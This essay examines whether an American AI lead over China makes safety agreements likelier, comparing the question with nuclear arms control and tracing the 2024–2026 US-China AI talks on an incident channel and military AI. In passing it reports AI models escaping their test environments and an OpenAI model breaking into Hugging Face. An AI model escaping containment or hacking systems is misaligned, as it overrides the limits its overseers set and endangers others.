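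The United States sped up its nuclear weapons work after its lead over the Soviet Union shrank. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against rushing to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, arguing that the existing arsenal was enough to deter an attack. But President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. This case and the previous one suggest that governments speed up when they lose a lead but don't necessarily slow down when they gain one.

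AI companies were more cautious in 2026 than Aschenbrenner had expected. While Anthropic was ahead, it at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back his company's AI development. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

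Neither company had the 12-month lead over China that Anthropic considers desirable, so some caution is possible without a large lead. Public alarm about AI had been growing, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest. Competition still mattered, though, and Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". An announcement of a slowdown is also weaker evidence than a measured slowdown.

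The US government was less cautious than the companies. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and Xi both rejected calls from the American AI industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

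Bessent held the companies responsible, blaming OpenAI's management for its models' break-in at Hugging Face and saying that the labs could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent Says US and China Will Hold More AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen in Two Months", 2026). They could, but the model shows why each lab might wait for the others. The US government could make them all slow down together but chose not to.

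One episode does support the claim that a bigger lead would help. African Futures and Innovation writes that the US government temporarily blocked exports of Mythos because it was so dangerous, then gave in for fear of losing its narrow lead over China. With a two-year lead, it might have kept the block in place. But by September, Trump was saying that the lead was large, and he still refused to slow down, treating the large lead as a reason not to restrict AI.

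On this evidence, a lead makes caution cheaper, but leaders don't reliably choose it. The companies' slowdowns are the best sign that some might.

### An offer made from a monopoly

The second claim is that rivals will agree to rules once they know they can't win. The United States tested something like this in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission.

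The Baruch Plan would have put uranium mines and any plant that could make bomb material under an international authority. Countries that broke the rules would have faced punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have stopped making bombs and given up the ones it had, but only once the system was working.

This was a generous offer by the standards of great powers, but it looked different from Moscow because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans then changed their minds, the Soviets would have had no bomb and would already have revealed their secrets.

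The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the details of enforcement later. The Americans would then have had to trust Stalin, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk.

The commission approved the American plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan was useless without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb less than three years later.

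Critics of a clear AI leader can fairly cite this failure, but the monopoly may not have caused it. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1945 and might have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory. The two countries were also falling out over Germany, Iran and eastern Europe. Stalin might have said no even if the Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear weapons.

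The comparison still raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain over superintelligence, in which rivals would also have to give up their projects first and rely on the leader's promises. Baruch at least offered to give up the American bombs eventually, while Aschenbrenner's leader would keep its superintelligence.

### Agreements made near parity

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

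The Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States by then. The Soviets had more missiles and the Americans had more warheads and bombers, but neither could escape retaliation, and neither expected to win by building more. Each also gained by limiting the other's defences, because it then needed fewer missiles to be sure of getting through them.

The two governments could also check most of what they had promised. They could use satellites to count silos and watch shipyards, and they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the other needed to see. In 1946, inspectors would have had to go into mines and factories.

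A country that refuses to limit a technology it leads in can regret it when the lead ends. The agreements left out multiple warheads that a single missile could carry to different targets. The United States was ahead in that technology and didn't want to give up its advantage. Within a few years the Soviets had it too, and could put more warheads on their larger missiles. In the late 1970s, American strategists worried that those missiles could destroy American silos in a first strike.

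Chip controls may be the AI equivalent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two countries kept chip export controls out of their AI talks in September 2026. American officials were willing to discuss accidents, which threaten both countries, but not the export controls that keep China behind.

### Whether rivals have to be equal

African Futures and Innovation calls parity "likely a prerequisite" for progress on AI governance, and gives the nuclear non-proliferation system and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples of what parity made possible. But the agency began work in 1957, when the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The United States was still well ahead in 1963, when the two countries set up their hotline and, with Britain, banned most nuclear tests. The Cuban missile crisis had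 frightened both superpowers, and neither agreement required the weaker one to accept permanent inferiority.

States have even accepted unequal limits on their arms. At the time of the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, but it offered to scrap 30 large warships, finished and unfinished, if others made cuts too. Britain accepted equality with the United States, and Japan accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to each of them. In return, Japan got a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The limits lasted until the mid-1930s, when Japan pulled out because it had come to resent the ratio.

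So parity isn't strictly necessary. The leader in that case offered real cuts, and the weaker state got something it could use.

Anthropic makes almost the opposite claim, that talks with China are most likely to be productive if the United States has a large advantage. It also calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian governments. But a leader that insists on terms too favourable to itself can prevent an agreement. Suppose an agreement to prevent AI accidents would spare the two countries a combined 10 points of damage, but the weaker one would lose 3 points from secrets exposed by inspections. If the leader uses its strength to take 8 of the 10 points, the weaker country gains only 2, less than it would lose through inspections, so it refuses.

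A lead could also help by convincing a rival that it has nothing to gain from racing. But in 1946 the American monopoly only convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb. Anthropic's claim would be more plausible if the United States combined its lead with concessions that it couldn't easily take back, as it did in 1922, but a country that thinks a lead is vital will find those concessions hard to make.

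### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China have negotiated about AI while the gap between them was somewhere between parity and a clear lead. In May 2024, their officials met in Geneva for their first talks specifically about AI's risks. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without a second round.

Biden and Xi made more progress at a summit in Lima that November, where they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. The pledge required little of either government, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It didn't provide for inspections or cover AI used to advise leaders or warn them of an attack. Still, it is another case of agreement without parity, since China had far fewer nuclear weapons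 than the United States.

The talks resumed under Trump as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September 2026, in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

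By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments had confirmed a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *Urgent* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, matches the American account on both points. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House promised another exchange "by November", while China's State Council promised one "in November". The White House also said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

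The U.S. and China hadn't settled how the channel would work. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each country would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a plan for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss in November?"). The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what would happen to a country that failed to report one. The plan would also give more countries a say. It was more ambitious than anything the governments had announced, and it suggests that at least some people in Beijing took the dialogue seriously.

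The size of the American lead doesn't explain this progress very well. The gap between American and Chinese models was a matter of months throughout, yet the talks went from one inconclusive meeting to a presidential agreement. The more obvious changes were a truce in the trade war and a summer in which AI systems from both countries escaped their test environments.

Sarah Kreps, quoted by ABC News, thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. The result fits her view, since neither side had to slow down or give up any chips.

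### The November understanding

Details of the dialogue remained vague through the autumn. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When Will the US-China AI Dialogue First Meet?", 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

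Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI.

China's published account doesn't confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had been saying much the same since July. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim, but also with there being no agreement. The 2024 pledge was firmer because both governments published it.

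| Date | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Humans should control the decision to use them | Same commitment |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Both agreed | Both agreed |
| November 2026 | Military AI | Humans should always be involved in decisions | AI should stay under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

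Bessent described the agreement inconsistently. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would rule out a drone that chooses which truck to hit, and perhaps a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The second might allow both, as long as a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

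It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI, and the White House could count that as the promised exchange. But neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview afterwards describes a separate session on risk definitions or reporting rules. Officials could have held one privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

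Placing the talks under economic officials gives AI attention it might not get otherwise, because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, already know each other and meet regularly. But their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new tariff fight could end the AI talks too. Neither man has authority over weapons, so a serious promise about military AI would need the two defence ministries.

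### What either country could check

Satellites cannot show whether an officer approved a drone strike or the drone chose the target itself. The same drone can work either way, and a software update can switch it between the two. To verify the November understanding, each country would have to let the other examine its command software and records, which would also reveal how to defeat them.

Even full records might not show how carefully officers review targets, because an officer who approves a target after a few seconds leaves the same log entry as one who spends ten minutes on it.

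The incident channel would be easier to test, because each government could at least find out whether the other answers. It may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

Getting a country to report its own accidents is harder. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. When the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, however, the Soviet government told the world only after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. An AI accident may not leave anything for other countries to detect.

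The break-in at Hugging Face would have been difficult to report through the channel because it involved an American developer's unreleased model, and a full report to Beijing would have revealed how good that model was at hacking. China would have faced the same problem if Moonshot had discovered Kimi K3's escape in its own laboratory. A country with a larger lead has more to hide, so a clear leader could find it harder to report incidents promptly and honestly than a country whose rival already has similar models.
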